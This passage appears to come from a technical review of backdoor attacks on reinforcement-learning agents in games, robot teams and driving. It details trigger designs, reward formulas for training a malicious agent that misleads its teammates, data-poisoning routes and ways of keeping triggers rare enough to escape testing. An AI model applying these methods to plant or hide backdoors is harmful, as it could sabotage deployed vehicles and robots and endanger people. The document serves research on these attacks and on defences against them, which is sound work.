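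| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% → 17.0% | 32.9 | 66% | 50.1% → 83.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% → 10.9% | 17.2 | 61% | 29.7% → 34.4% |

*BACKDOORL*'s abstract reports that the victim's winning rate fell by 17% to 37%. The table shows that these are percentage points. In relative terms, the victim lost between 52% and 79% of its usual wins.

In humanoid Run to Goal, the victim lost less often when the trigger appeared, because 69% of those games ended in a tie. The paper's text reports that the victim's losing rate rose by 4% to 33%, which is wrong for this contest. The trigger helped an attacker who only wanted to stop the victim from winning, but an attacker who wanted to win would have done better without it.

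The published comparison also doesn't include games between a clean victim and a motionless opponent. An opponent that stands still should mostly help the victim, so adding this control would probably make the attack look stronger.

Longer triggers usually did more damage. In the ant race, the victim won 40.9% of games when its opponent stood still for five steps and 5.0% when it stood still for 100. But most games in a sample of 500 lasted only 60 to 70 steps, so an opponent that stood still for 50 of them would be easy to notice. Liu and colleagues found the reverse in Surround. When triggers took up 30% of play, the victim's return was 0.7 with four-step triggers and 6.5 with eight-step ones. One likely reason is that an attacker can fit only half as many of the longer triggers into the same share of a game.

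Shifting to the left or bending the left arm also worked as a trigger, and the victim won between 0% and 23% of games against opponents that did so. The researchers preferred standing still as a compromise between a trigger that looks strange and one that resembles normal play. They describe it as indiscernible to the human eye, but report no test with human viewers. The compromise also depends on the setting, since on a road, a car stopping at a red light would set off this kind of trigger.

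The researchers tested a possible defence by retraining the victims on 1,000 normal games. The victims' winning rate against the trigger recovered by 7 to 15 percentage points in three contests but fell by 5 points in humanoid Run to Goal. The researchers suggest that normal games reinforce the winning behaviour without erasing the losing behaviour, because the trigger seldom appears in those games.

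### Teammates that cannot always see each other

In those contests, the victim can observe its nearby opponent, but a robot in a team may be behind a wall when a teammate performs the trigger. Chen, Qiu and Zhang (2022) designed an attack for this case in *Backdoor Attacks on Multiagent Collaborative Systems*. They assume that the user pays a cloud platform to train a whole team, and that a malicious contractor there can change the team's rewards and the agents' actions, but not their observations or weights. One agent later triggers the backdoor in all its teammates. The attacks in *BLAST* and *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead plant the backdoor in a single agent.

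An unseen trigger also spoils the training. After each trigger, the attacker reverses the sign of the team's rewards for the rest of the game. If the teammates saw nothing unusual, the network now receives opposite lessons for the same observations. In the simplest case, where an action is normally worth $V$ and a share $p$ of the training examples have reversed rewards, the learned value tends towards

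$$(1-p)V + p(-V) = (1-2p)V.$$

When half the examples are reversed, this is zero for every action, so the network cannot distinguish good moves from bad ones. Chen, Qiu and Zhang generated normal and triggered games in about equal numbers after an initial period of clean training, so their attack needed triggers that teammates would notice.

They measured this with two small networks that turn an observation into a list of numbers. One, $\bar{E}$, keeps its random starting weights. The other, $E$, learns to copy its output, but only on observations from normal games. The two therefore agree on familiar observations and tend to disagree on unfamiliar ones. The distance between them gives each observation a novelty score:

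$$r_{obs}(o) = \lVert E(o) - \bar{E}(o) \rVert.$$

A separate trigger policy then learns when the malicious agent $i$ should act. At each step it chooses $d_t = 1$ to perform a trigger action or $d_t = 0$ to play normally, and it earns

$$r^{tri}_t = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{k \neq i} r_{obs}(o_{k,t+1}) - \alpha\, d_t.$$

The first term is the average novelty of what the $n-1$ teammates observe next, and $\alpha$ is the penalty for each trigger action. The agent therefore learns to take trigger actions when its teammates will notice them and to play normally otherwise. It also needs a one-bit signal from the attacker or a timer before it can start. Without this requirement, the team would fail in every game and the user would never deploy it.

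Chen, Qiu and Zhang tested the attack on teams trained with QMIX in simulated StarCraft battles. Without triggers, the backdoored teams' average returns were within 0.4 points of the clean teams'. The next table shows average returns over 128 battles when the malicious agent was allowed to perform triggers. The clean team, included for comparison, had no malicious agent.

| Team | Clean team | Malicious agent with clean teammates | Malicious agent with backdoored teammates |
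|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical units | 18.7 | 6.9 | 0.05 |
| Eight identical units | 18.7 | 8.9 | 0.7 |
| Mixed team, attacker controls a marauder | 19.2 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Mixed team, attacker controls the medivac | 19.2 | 12.3 | 1.1 |

The middle column matters most for judging the attack because it shows that 38% to 65% of the total loss occurred even with clean teammates, once one member stopped cooperating. A winning team collects the reward for destroying every enemy unit, so a return of 7, where 19 is normal, suggests that the team was already losing most battles. The backdoor in the teammates added to the loss, making a likely defeat nearly total.

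The attack was weaker when the attacker controlled one of the mixed team's seven marines, its most common unit. The teammates' observations then barely differed from those in normal battles, and the method did no better than a version of BACKDOORL adapted for teams. An attacker would therefore want to control a unit that the rest of the team notices and relies on. In the other battles, teams backdoored with the adapted BACKDOORL played well without the trigger but often didn't lose when it appeared. When Chen, Qiu and Zhang replaced the novelty score with random numbers in one battle, both normal play and the attack became erratic.

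The 2022 preprint tests no defences. The journal version, *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems* (2026), adds a study of defences, but its abstract does not name them. The attack's design suggests two possible defences. A careful reader of the program could find the malicious agent's extra input, additional network and means of receiving the signal. A developer could also train the same pair of encoders on games known to be clean and watch for high novelty scores. But a few trigger actions change the average score only slightly, so this monitor might miss them or raise many false alarms.

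### How often a trigger would occur by chance

An invented example shows why ordinary testing would struggle to find a sequential trigger. Suppose that a backdoor in a car responds to four manoeuvres by a nearby vehicle, and that each matches by chance in 1 of 50 encounters. If the matches are independent, all four occur together with probability

$$p = \left(\tfrac{1}{50}\right)^4 = \frac{1}{6{,}250{,}000}.$$

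If each encounter has a chance $p$ of containing the trigger, the chance that $n$ encounters contain it at least once is $1-(1-p)^n$, or roughly $1-e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. With $p$ at about $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$, a million test encounters would have about a 15% chance of including the trigger, and a 95% chance would take almost 19 million. A fleet would set off the backdoor by accident about 16 times in 100 million encounters.

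An accomplice could still perform all four manoeuvres on purpose, and 16 accidental failures across a large fleet might look like unrelated faults. A tester who triggered the backdoor by chance would see one failure in a million runs and would have to replay the encounter to find the cause.

The trigger's rate changes a lot if the manoeuvres are not independent. Manoeuvres tend to come in groups, because a driver who brakes sharply is more likely to change lane next. If the first manoeuvre matches in 1 of 50 encounters, but each later one follows the one before it with probability 1 in 5, the full sequence occurs once in 6,250 encounters. It would then occur about 160 times in a million tests and about 16,000 times across the fleet. An attacker who knew this would choose manoeuvres that rarely follow one another, which could make the trigger much rarer than 1 in 6.25 million. The backdoor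 would go off more often if the policy also responded to similar manoeuvres.

Encounters also depend on each other. The sequence might occur every week at one awkward junction and never elsewhere in the country, so all 16 accidents could happen in one town. A million simulated encounters may all use the same model of how people drive, and if that model never produces one of the four manoeuvres, running more tests will not reveal the trigger.

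Experiments provide little data to replace these invented rates. Liu and colleagues found that, against a normal opponent in Surround, a backdoored policy made its target moves at rates of 0.7% for a four-step response and 0.09% for an eight-step one. These figures include moves the policy made for other reasons, so they do not give the rate of accidental activation.

Testers can improve their odds of finding a trigger by trying out sequences of opponent moves and concentrating on those that lower the victim's reward, as Plan2Cleanse does. How much this helps depends on whether part of a trigger already has some effect. With 50 possible manoeuvres at each of four steps, testers who could check after each step whether the sequence was correct so far would need at most 200 attempts. If nothing changes until the sequence is complete, they might have to try all 6.25 million combinations. Chen,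 Chin and colleagues acknowledge that their search may miss low-probability triggers, and they suggest repeating it from different random starting points.

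## How one backdoored agent can make a whole team fail

Cooperating agents learn to rely on what their teammates usually do, so an attacker who triggers a backdoor in one agent can disrupt the others. Suppose three drones are each searching a strip of a field and have learned to keep apart. If the backdoor makes one drift into its neighbour's strip, the neighbour moves over, which may push the third out of position. The two clean drones are responding as they were trained to, but part of the field goes unsearched.

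In the notation of the Dec-POMDP, the disturbance takes one step to reach a teammate:

$$a_{k,t} \;\rightarrow\; s_{t+1} \;\rightarrow\; o_{i,t+1} \;\rightarrow\; a_{i,t+1}.$$

Agent $k$'s action changes the next state, which changes what teammate $i$ observes and therefore what $i$ does. Agent $i$'s action changes what other agents observe, so the effect can spread to agents that never saw $k$.

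*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) reports an attack on real robot swarms and describes two problems for an attacker. The "influence problem" is that all the agents affect one another, so an attack on one also changes what the others do. The "cooperation problem" is that changing the teammates' actions may do little harm, because a team often has several good ways to do its task.

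An attacker can also exploit this dependence without a backdoor, but a backdoor adds concealment. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an attack on StarCraft teams that trains an adversarial policy, then generates small, misleading changes to an agent's input. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues took over one team member and used its behaviour to mislead the others, whose observations of it were genuine.

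### Backdoors in every agent, then in one

MARNet, by Chen, Zheng and Gong, plants a backdoor in the whole team. As Fang and colleagues describe it, the attacker uses a previously trained expert model to find the worst actions for the poisoned agents, and alters the team rewards so that the agents learn to take them. Any agent that sees the trigger misbehaves immediately.

To test their detector, Yu and colleagues reproduced MARNet with a texture in the scene as the trigger. Over 1,000 rounds, the trigger cut the team's winning rate from 99.1% to 21.9% with QMIX, and from 95.1% to 35.7% with COMA, an algorithm whose central critic estimates how much each agent's action contributed to the team's result. The reproduction is independent of the group that developed MARNet, but three of the researchers also worked on BLAST, so it is not independent of the other main research group in this area.

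The teams won between a fifth and a third of their games even though every agent had the backdoor. One possible reason is that each agent misbehaves only when it sees the trigger, so agents elsewhere keep playing normally.

One4All (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) poisons a single agent. Yu and colleagues describe two techniques, SNPA and TAPA, that tamper with that agent's observations or rewards. According to Fang and colleagues, the trigger is a distance between units, and training rewards the agent for taking one specified action when the distance condition is met. An attacker can easily control distance, but units in a battle constantly move closer together and further apart, so a common distance would set off the backdoor by accident.

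Fang and colleagues argue that One4All neglects the mutual influence between agents, which can weaken or even block an attack. They make the same criticism of the attack by Chen, Qiu and Zhang. They describe that attack as poisoning a single agent, but it also backdoors the teammates.

Poisoning one agent while the whole team is still learning can also corrupt what the others learn. *Single-agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* considers games with a unique Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing theirs alone. The paper shows that an adversary who corrupts one agent's reward signals can make the learning settle away from that equilibrium. The total corruption needed grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, so the average corruption per round shrinks towards zero. For the two algorithms analysed in detail, faster learning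 came with less tolerance for corruption. BLAST's attacker instead starts with a fully trained team and changes only one member.

### How BLAST trains the malicious agent

BLAST's trigger is a short sequence of positions relative to the backdoored agent. On two of the three StarCraft maps, an enemy unit starts at the edge of the agent's view and moves towards the agent and back twice. Each of the five resulting positions must fall within a narrow range. In *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, BLAST's 2024 predecessor, the enemy's horizontal distance alternates between about 9 and 6 map units, and each range is 0.2 units wide.

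A human player might find the trigger sequence hard to perform. In the experiments, software waited until an enemy unit was in the right starting position, controlled it for the trigger moves and then returned it to the game's own program. The results show that the policy can recognise the sequence, but not that a person could reliably produce it.

Once the trigger sequence is complete, an attack period of $L$ steps begins. Fang and colleagues set $L$ to 20 or 40, depending on the task. They say the harm comes after the trigger instead of alongside it, and believe this is why existing detectors mostly missed the attack. Their training procedure starts changing the agent's reward on the step that completes the trigger, but the damage takes longer to appear because the teammates need time to react and the enemy needs time to take advantage.

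Outside the attack period, the agent earns the ordinary team reward. During it, the attacker replaces that reward with two terms. The first pulls the teammates towards a known bad situation:

$$r^{FS}_t = -\sum_{i \neq k} \left\lVert \hat{o}_{i,t+1} - o^{fail}_i \right\rVert.$$

Here $\hat{o}_{i,t+1}$ is what teammate $i$ observes after the malicious action, and $o^{fail}_i$ is its "failure observation". The attacker finds these failure observations by recording many games, some played with random actions, and taking the observations that followed the step with the lowest team reward. The term rises towards zero as the teammates' observations approach their failure observations.

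This way of finding failures is crude. The StarCraft reward never falls below zero, and a team can score zero because nobody is fighting yet. Many harmless moments therefore tie with real failures for the lowest reward, and the published procedure has no rule for choosing between them.

The second term counts how many teammates change their next action because of what the backdoored agent did:

$$r^{AD}_t = \sum_{i \neq k} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{a}_{i,t+1} \neq a_{i,t+1}\right].$$

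The influence term counts the teammates who respond differently when the backdoored agent takes a malicious action instead of a clean one. To calculate it, the training program saves the state of the game, lets the agent take the action a clean policy would choose, and records what each teammate does next. It then returns to the saved state and repeats the step with the malicious action. The teammates' current actions are the same both times, so any difference in what they do next comes from the backdoored agent's action. If three of seven teammates respond differently, the term equals 3. Fang and colleagues adapted this one-way measure of influence from the adversarial minority influence attack.

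After scaling both terms to the range of the ordinary reward, the attacker combines them:

$$r_t = (1-\lambda)\, r^{FS}_t + \lambda\, r^{AD}_t.$$

In the main experiments, the reward's two terms have equal weight ($\lambda = 0.5$). Only the backdoored agent learns from this reward. The attacker keeps the teammates' policies frozen but must still run them, because the second term depends on how the teammates would respond. A firm that supplies one robot to a mixed team might not have working copies of its competitors' policies.

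The attacker also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Chen, Qiu and Zhang considered this kind of comparison for their own attack but rejected it because it makes simulation much more complex and is infeasible in a real environment.

### Results in StarCraft

In a 2026 IEEE journal paper, Fang and colleagues tested the attack in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a standard set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit against enemies run by the game. The table gives win rates for the clean team, then for the team with one backdoored member, with and without the trigger.

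| Team | Algorithm | Clean team | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three marines | VDN | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Three marines | QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Three marines | MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% | 86.5% |
| Two stalkers, three zealots | VDN | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% | 95.5% |
| Two stalkers, three zealots | QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% | 98.0% |
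| Two stalkers, three zealots | MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% | 83.0% |
| Eight marines | VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% | 96.7% |
| Eight marines | QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% | 95.1% |
| Eight marines | MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% | 81.1% |

The trigger made a team that almost always won lose almost every battle. Teams trained with MAPPO did somewhat better, winning 13% to 18% of triggered battles. The backdoor was also easier to notice under MAPPO, because even without the trigger it lowered the team's win rate by up to 7 percentage points, compared with 3 or less under VDN and QMIX after rounding.

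Fang and colleagues do not explain why MAPPO was more robust. One possible reason is that BLAST's training relies on replaying stored poisoned games, which suits VDN and QMIX, whereas MAPPO normally learns from recent games and limits the size of each update. Chance could also explain part of the difference, because the published results do not show how much training runs varied.

### How the agent draws its teammates away

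StarCraft teams with no backdoored agent win by having several units shoot at the same enemy until it dies. In the battles that Fang and colleagues illustrate, the backdoored agent leaves the fight after the trigger but stays where its teammates can see it. Some teammates follow it into poor positions, or stop shooting and start moving. The enemy then attacks the remaining units while they have less support, and the backdoored agent is the last of its team to die.

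A clean teammate probably responds this way because a unit that moved during training was usually doing something useful, such as finding a better position. Its training gave it no reason to treat the movement as malicious now.

In the 2024 forerunner's example, the attack ran from step 11 to step 30. A similar battle without the attack was over by step 31, with four of the eight marines still alive, so the backdoor controlled the agent for most of the length of a normal battle. These examples come from individual battles, and neither paper reports how often teammates followed the agent across all tests.

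Fang and colleagues call the effect of one agent on the whole team "leverage". But a team also becomes weaker simply because one of its members stops fighting. A simple model of combat known as Lanchester's square law gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It assumes that each side loses units in proportion to the number of enemies still shooting. If $A$ is the number of units in the team, $B$ the number of enemies and $k$ an enemy's strength relative to a team member's, then

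$$A^2 - kB^2$$

stays constant during the battle. In the normal battle above, eight units beat eight enemies with four survivors, which gives $k = 0.75$. With the same $k$, seven units would beat eight enemies with only one survivor, while two units would lose to three. A missing member might therefore explain the defeat of a three-unit team, but would only bring an eight-unit team close to even. The model ignores position and range, and one battle is very little to calibrate it on.

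Fang and colleagues do not report a direct test in which the agent stands idle during the attack period, without any training to mislead its teammates, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from the agent misleading its teammates and how much from the loss of its own contribution.

### Which part of the reward does the damage

Fang and colleagues used VDN to test different values of $\lambda$, the weight between a reward term for failure and one for changing teammates' actions. The attack success rate was 84.4% with only the failure term, 16.4% with only the term for changing teammates' actions, and 96.7% with equal weights.

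The low figure illustrates the cooperation problem. A marine that shoots at a different enemy has changed its action, but this may do the team very little harm. With the failure term, the agent learns to push its teammates toward failure, and rewarding changed actions then makes the attack more effective.

An attack success rate of 16.4% means the team still won about 80% of its battles when the trigger appeared, even though one member got no reward for fighting during the attack period. This suggests that an eight-unit team can often win with an unhelpful member. But the agent started from a clean policy, so it may have kept fighting because the second term was too weak to change its learned behavior.

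The 2024 forerunner used a simpler first term. During the attack period it reversed the ordinary reward $R_t$ within its normal range:

$$r^e_t = R_{max} + R_{min} - R_t.$$

The agent then received a low reward when the team did well and a high one when the team did badly. The pattern was similar with different weights on the eight-marine map.

| Weight on changing teammates' actions | Attack success, VDN | Attack success, QMIX |
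|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.1% | 69.0% |
| 0.2 | 90.6% | 82.4% |
| 0.5 | 91.6% | 90.7% |
| 0.8 | 68.6% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 13.2% | 11.2% |

At equal weights, replacing the reversed reward with the failure term raised the attack's success rate from 91.6% to 96.7% under VDN and from 90.7% to 95.1% under QMIX. Simply reversing the team's reward works nearly as well, so the attack does not depend on well-chosen failure observations.

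Fang and colleagues also tried poisoning 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of training games. Poisoning more games made the attack stronger but damaged normal play more, and they chose 5% for the marine maps.

### Pursuit

BLAST had a less final effect in Pursuit, a game in which eight agents try to surround ten moving evaders. Each agent earns 5 points when it helps surround an evader and loses 0.01 points every step. The trigger was an evader moving around a small square near the backdoored agent, and the attack lasted 40 steps.

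Under both VDN and QMIX, the team's reward in triggered games fell as backdoor training progressed, while its reward in normal games returned to roughly its original level. Fang and colleagues also compared a clean game and a triggered game that started from the same random seed. In the triggered game, every clean teammate earned less during the attack. Most were out of position when it ended, so they did not immediately start catching evaders again.

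The team then went back to catching evaders, so the attack delayed the task without preventing it. In StarCraft, a unit that dies during the attack period stays dead afterwards. One agent's bad behaviour does more lasting harm when mistakes can't be undone.

### Do larger teams absorb the loss?

Larger teams did not reliably cope better with a backdoored agent in BLAST's experiments, even though each member was a smaller part of the team. Under VDN, the average return fell by 86% in the three-agent team and by 49% in both the five-agent and eight-agent teams, but all three teams lost almost every battle.

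The scoring system accounts for some of the difference. In the benchmark's usual settings, a team earns one point for each hit point of damage to enemies, 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning, and the total is rescaled so that a full score is 20. A marine has 45 hit points, so the maximum before rescaling is $3 \times 55 + 200 = 365$ against three marines and $8 \times 55 + 200 = 640$ against eight. The winning bonus is 55% of the smaller team's maximum but only 31% of the larger team's, so losing a battle automatically takes away a bigger share of the smaller team's return.

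The table separates the bonus from the points for fighting. The third column gives the approximate share of the available fighting points each team still earned in the battles it lost. This share is calculated from the published returns under these settings.

| Team (VDN) | Fall in return | Fighting points earned in defeat | Attack period | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three marines | 86% | 30% | 20 steps | 5% |
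| Two stalkers, three zealots | 49% | 59% | 40 steps | 2% |
| Eight marines | 49% | 71% | 20 steps | 5% |

By this measure, larger teams fought better before losing, but the maps differed in more than team size. The five-agent team had different types of unit and a longer attack period, and the three-agent team had a shorter trigger. Three maps are too few to separate these effects. A clearer test would change only the number of agents on each side and keep the units, trigger and attack period the same.

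The value of partial resilience also depends on the task. A warehouse team that moves 71% of its parcels has done most of its job, but an army that does 71% of the possible damage before dying has still lost. BLAST tested only one backdoored agent, and a larger team could contain more than one, especially if its members share a network.

### From StarCraft to physical systems

In StarCraft, poor coordination leads to losses unusually quickly because the two sides are evenly matched in numbers, the enemy attacks as soon as a gap opens, and dead units don't return. Robots in a warehouse or on a farm rarely face an opponent that exploits every mistake, so a misbehaving robot would more often cause delays, blocked routes or unfinished work. In a few physical tasks, such as two robots carrying a heavy load together, one bad movement could cause immediate, irreversible harm.

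The game also gives its agents exact positions. A BLAST trigger depends on ranges 0.2 units wide, which a physical robot might miss if its sensors are noisy or the attacker's vehicle is slightly out of place. Wider ranges would help the attacker but would also cause more accidental activations.

BLAST's clean teammates are entirely learned policies, the same ones the attacker trained against. In a physical team, developers may add fixed rules, such as requiring a robot to stay in its assigned area even if a neighbour leaves. Such a rule would limit how far one agent could draw the others away. An operator could also remove a robot that had stopped doing its job, which no one did during the StarCraft battles. If the other suppliers updated their policies, the teammates might respond differently to the malicious agent's movements, and the attack could weaken even if no one had discovered it.

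## Driving: exposure, experiments and likely consequences

Cars that learn to drive among other cars rarely form a team. The policy trains among many simulated road users, but it usually earns a reward for its own journey, and no teammates depend on it on the road. BLAST's results, in which one backdoored agent misleads the others, therefore apply to only a few driving systems. Behaviour triggers apply to many more, because every car has to react to the drivers around it.

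### Learned policies on real roads

Some developers train driving policies by self-play, in which copies of one policy share a simulated road and learn by interacting with each other. *TerraZero* (2026), a paper about a driving simulator, explains that self-play is appealing because the traffic improves along with the policy, which makes situations harder without anyone having to design them. It describes a system called Gigaflow as the most comprehensive demonstration of self-play for driving. *CaRL* (2025) notes that Gigaflow's developers showed their policy could transfer from one simulator to others. Such transfer doesn't establish that the policy would work on public roads.

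Researchers who hope to deploy a self-play policy in Tartu, Estonia, trained several on a map of the city. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that these policies fell short of Gigaflow on two benchmarks. They ignored stop signs, exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. A hostile driver could take advantage of this reliance without any backdoor by refusing to give way. Policies trained only to maximise reward may also behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people, according to *SPACeR* (2025).

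At least one carmaker has put a driving system trained through self-play on real roads. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi EV, describes two networks. The first, DriveRL, has 5.7 million parameters and learns by reinforcement in simulated worlds built from recorded drives. It receives structured data about the cars around it instead of images. Training took about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors, which can run up to 196,608 worlds at once. The second network learns to imitate the first one's driving from camera images.

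By default, DriveRL controls one car in each simulated world, while recordings or simple rules control the rest. In the self-play version, it also controls some of the other cars. Xiaomi's engineers use this version for real-world deployment because they think recorded and rule-based traffic does not respond to a car as real drivers do. Self-play made little difference on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives, and the engineers attribute this to the simple rules that control the benchmark's traffic. One company's report does not show how common self-play is in deployed driving systems.

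Reinforcement learning was used on a motorway earlier, in a different role. In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium ran 100 automated vehicles on Interstate 24 in Nashville. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) lists UC Berkeley, Rutgers-Camden, Temple and Vanderbilt as the consortium's main partners. The vehicles used reinforcement-learning controllers to smooth traffic flow, and *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) calls this the largest field test of its kind. Although the vehicles shared this purpose, they may not have been trained as a team.

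A clearer case of MARL in service is the system on the same motorway, Interstate 24, covered in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025). Its agents set speed limits, and people do the driving. Cars that learn to cooperate with each other are mostly a research subject. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes one example, CoPO, as a method for simulated traffic in which agents shift between cooperating and competing.

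### Labels, recordings and simulators

In Chen and colleagues' scenario, the attacker works for an outside firm that labels driving data for developers. This is realistic. They point out that two well-known driving datasets, nuScenes and PandaSet, credit the company Scale AI for labelling, and that a third, BDD100K, used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Many research groups and companies train on the same public datasets, so one dishonest supplier could affect several of these groups and companies.

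The attack requires more than false labels. The attacker adds whole drives in which accomplice cars perform the trigger, replaces the victim's steering and throttle with the target action, and sets the reward to half of the maximum final reward. A labelling firm normally marks where the cars and pedestrians are, while the car itself records the steering. An annotator would therefore need permission to edit data unrelated to labelling. A supplier of complete driving records, such as simulated ones, would be better placed to carry out the attack.

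Xiaomi's method blocks much of this route. The recordings provide the starting positions, surrounding traffic and destinations, but DriveRL tries out its own actions and the developer's code calculates the reward. False actions or rewards in the recordings would therefore not affect its training. An attacker would have to tamper with the simulator, as in Daze, or with the training code. Self-play also excludes SCAB's malicious training partners, such as driving agents downloaded from elsewhere, if every learned car is a copy of the developer's own policy.

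Other outside components come in later. Xiaomi's camera network builds on four published vision models, and one version also trains on 237,000 simulated scenes from a separate project. SPACeR uses a large model of human driving to supply part of the reward during self-play, so anyone who tampered with that model would control some of the rewards. These routes are inferred from how the systems work, not from backdoor experiments.

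Training in two stages might also remove a backdoor by accident. The camera network learns from DriveRL's behaviour in recorded scenes, where the other road users follow the recording. If DriveRL had a backdoor and the trigger never appeared in those scenes, the camera network would have no malicious response to copy. An attacker who could also contribute recordings might get round this.

A policy's memory limits the triggers it can recognise. DriveRL receives five evenly spaced snapshots of the traffic over 0.8 seconds, and the published camera network uses only current images. Neither could recognise a ten-second sequence of manoeuvres. Both could still respond to a particular arrangement of cars, so an attacker would have to design the trigger around the moment when the last car moves into place.

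### Two passing cars as a trigger

Chen and colleagues ran their experiments in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on easy, medium and hard maps, with crossroads and roundabouts on the harder ones. The simulator supplied the only learning car with a list of numbers, including its speed, its route and its distance from other vehicles within 50 metres. The policy therefore never had to find cars in raw camera or laser data, as a real car must before it can recognise any trigger made of traffic.

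To choreograph the accomplices, the researchers used temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. For two cars passing together, the condition is

$$\Phi = \phi_1 \wedge \phi_2, \qquad \phi_i = \mathbf{F}_{[t_s,\,t_e]}\,(\text{car } i \text{ is in region } \mathcal{R}_i).$$

The symbol $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point in the time window", and $\wedge$ means that both cars must comply. A program gives each accomplice a starting position and speed, simulates the drive and calculates a score, which is positive if the car reached its region in time. If the score is too low, the program changes the positions and speeds at random and repeats the simulation.

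Drives that miss the trigger condition by a wide margin can serve as counter-examples. They resemble the trigger, for example because only one car passes, but the victim's recorded driving stays correct, so the policy learns not to respond to them. Chen and colleagues added one counter-example for every poisoned drive. If their 10% poisoning rate counts only the poisoned drives, about a fifth of the dataset came from the attacker.

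The table shows how often the car failed to reach its destination safely when the target action was a sudden left turn. Each figure comes from 100 drives.

| Map | Trigger | Clean car, no trigger | Backdoored car, no trigger | Backdoored car, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Two cars pass together | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Easy | One passes, one overtakes | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Easy | One brakes, one overtakes | 0% | 0% | 90% |
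| Medium | Two cars pass together | 23% | 15% | 100% |
| Medium | One passes, one overtakes | 23% | 21% | 89% |
| Medium | One brakes, one overtakes | 23% | 34% | 73% |
| Hard | Two cars pass together | 18% | 33% | 100% |
| Hard | One passes, one overtakes | 18% | 29% | 100% |
| Hard | One brakes, one overtakes | 18% | 21% | 56% |

The car failed every time on every map when two other cars passed together. The braking trigger needs the most precise coordination and worked least well. With this trigger, the car failed 56% of the time on the hard map, but that includes drives that would have failed anyway, since the same car failed 21% of the time with no trigger. A later table in the paper appears to swap the medium and hard maps, so the figures here follow the main results.

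The comparison doesn't include a clean car that meets the trigger, so the manoeuvre itself could have caused some of the failures. In the counter-example tests, the backdoored car met manoeuvres that resembled the trigger and failed in at most 13% of drives on the medium and hard maps. These similar manoeuvres were therefore not especially dangerous in themselves, so the backdoor probably caused most of the failures.

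The counter-examples were essential to the attack. Without them, similar but harmless manoeuvres made the car fail in 78% to 100% of drives, depending on the map and the trigger. A car that swerves whenever a single vehicle passes would quickly fail road tests.

The results also depended on the learning algorithm. The main results come from COptiDICE, an algorithm that learns from fixed datasets. The table below gives results for two others, with two cars passing together as the trigger. BCQ limits the policy to actions similar to those in the data, and behaviour cloning imitates the recorded actions.

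| Algorithm | Map | Clean car, no trigger | Backdoored car, no trigger | Backdoored car, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | Easy | 0% | 0% | 69% |
| BCQ | Medium | 22% | 28% | 83% |
| BCQ | Hard | 0% | 37% | 78% |
| Behaviour cloning | Easy | 21% | 33% | 90% |
| Behaviour cloning | Medium | 42% | 45% | 71% |
| Behaviour cloning | Hard | 25% | 35% | 31% |

On the hard map, the trigger pulled the car trained by behaviour cloning well away from a clean car's path but did not make it fail more often. The backdoored BCQ car failed more than a third of its drives there even without the trigger, while a clean one never failed. That zero failure rate may be an error, because it means the clean car did better on the hard map than on the medium one. If it is right, a developer with a clean version for comparison would have noticed the problem at once.

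The researchers also tested sudden braking as the target action. The car failed every drive when the trigger was two cars passing together, and between 53% and 85% of drives with the other two triggers. They tried poisoning rates from 10% to 40%, and higher rates made the car's normal driving worse. Even 10% is a lot of data at a commercial scale. DriveRL's training worlds came from 922,703 recorded scenes, so 10% would be more than 92,000 scenes.

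### How often ordinary traffic would set it off

Chen and colleagues measured how often their triggers occur in real traffic, which few other papers on behaviour triggers do. They searched 50,000 records from NGSIM, a collection of vehicle movements on American roads in 2005 and 2006. One trigger, two cars passing a third together, occurred in 0.13% of passing events. The figures for the other two triggers, 0.10% and 0.065%, are rough because the researchers divided by the same count of passing events. They conclude that none of the triggers is common in daily driving.

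For one car this is reasonable, but a fleet would meet the triggers constantly. Suppose that a company runs 1,000 cars and that other vehicles pass each of them 100 times a day. At 0.13%, the fleet would see the trigger about

$$1{,}000 \times 100 \times 0.0013 = 130$$

times a day. If even a tenth of these encounters set off the backdoor, the company would have 13 unexplained swerves every day, all with two cars just ahead. An investigator would soon see the pattern.

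The policy might respond less often than this, because the NGSIM search used looser criteria than the training did. It might also respond more often. The input that Chen and colleagues describe covers the current moment, and the target action begins when another car is more than 10 metres away. A policy with no record of the past could not tell whether one car had just passed the other or the two had been driving side by side for a minute. Either way, an attacker who wanted to keep a backdoor hidden in a large fleet would need a much rarer trigger than these, and Chen and colleagues found more complicated triggers harder to implant.

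### A traffic-smoothing car that crashes or causes jams

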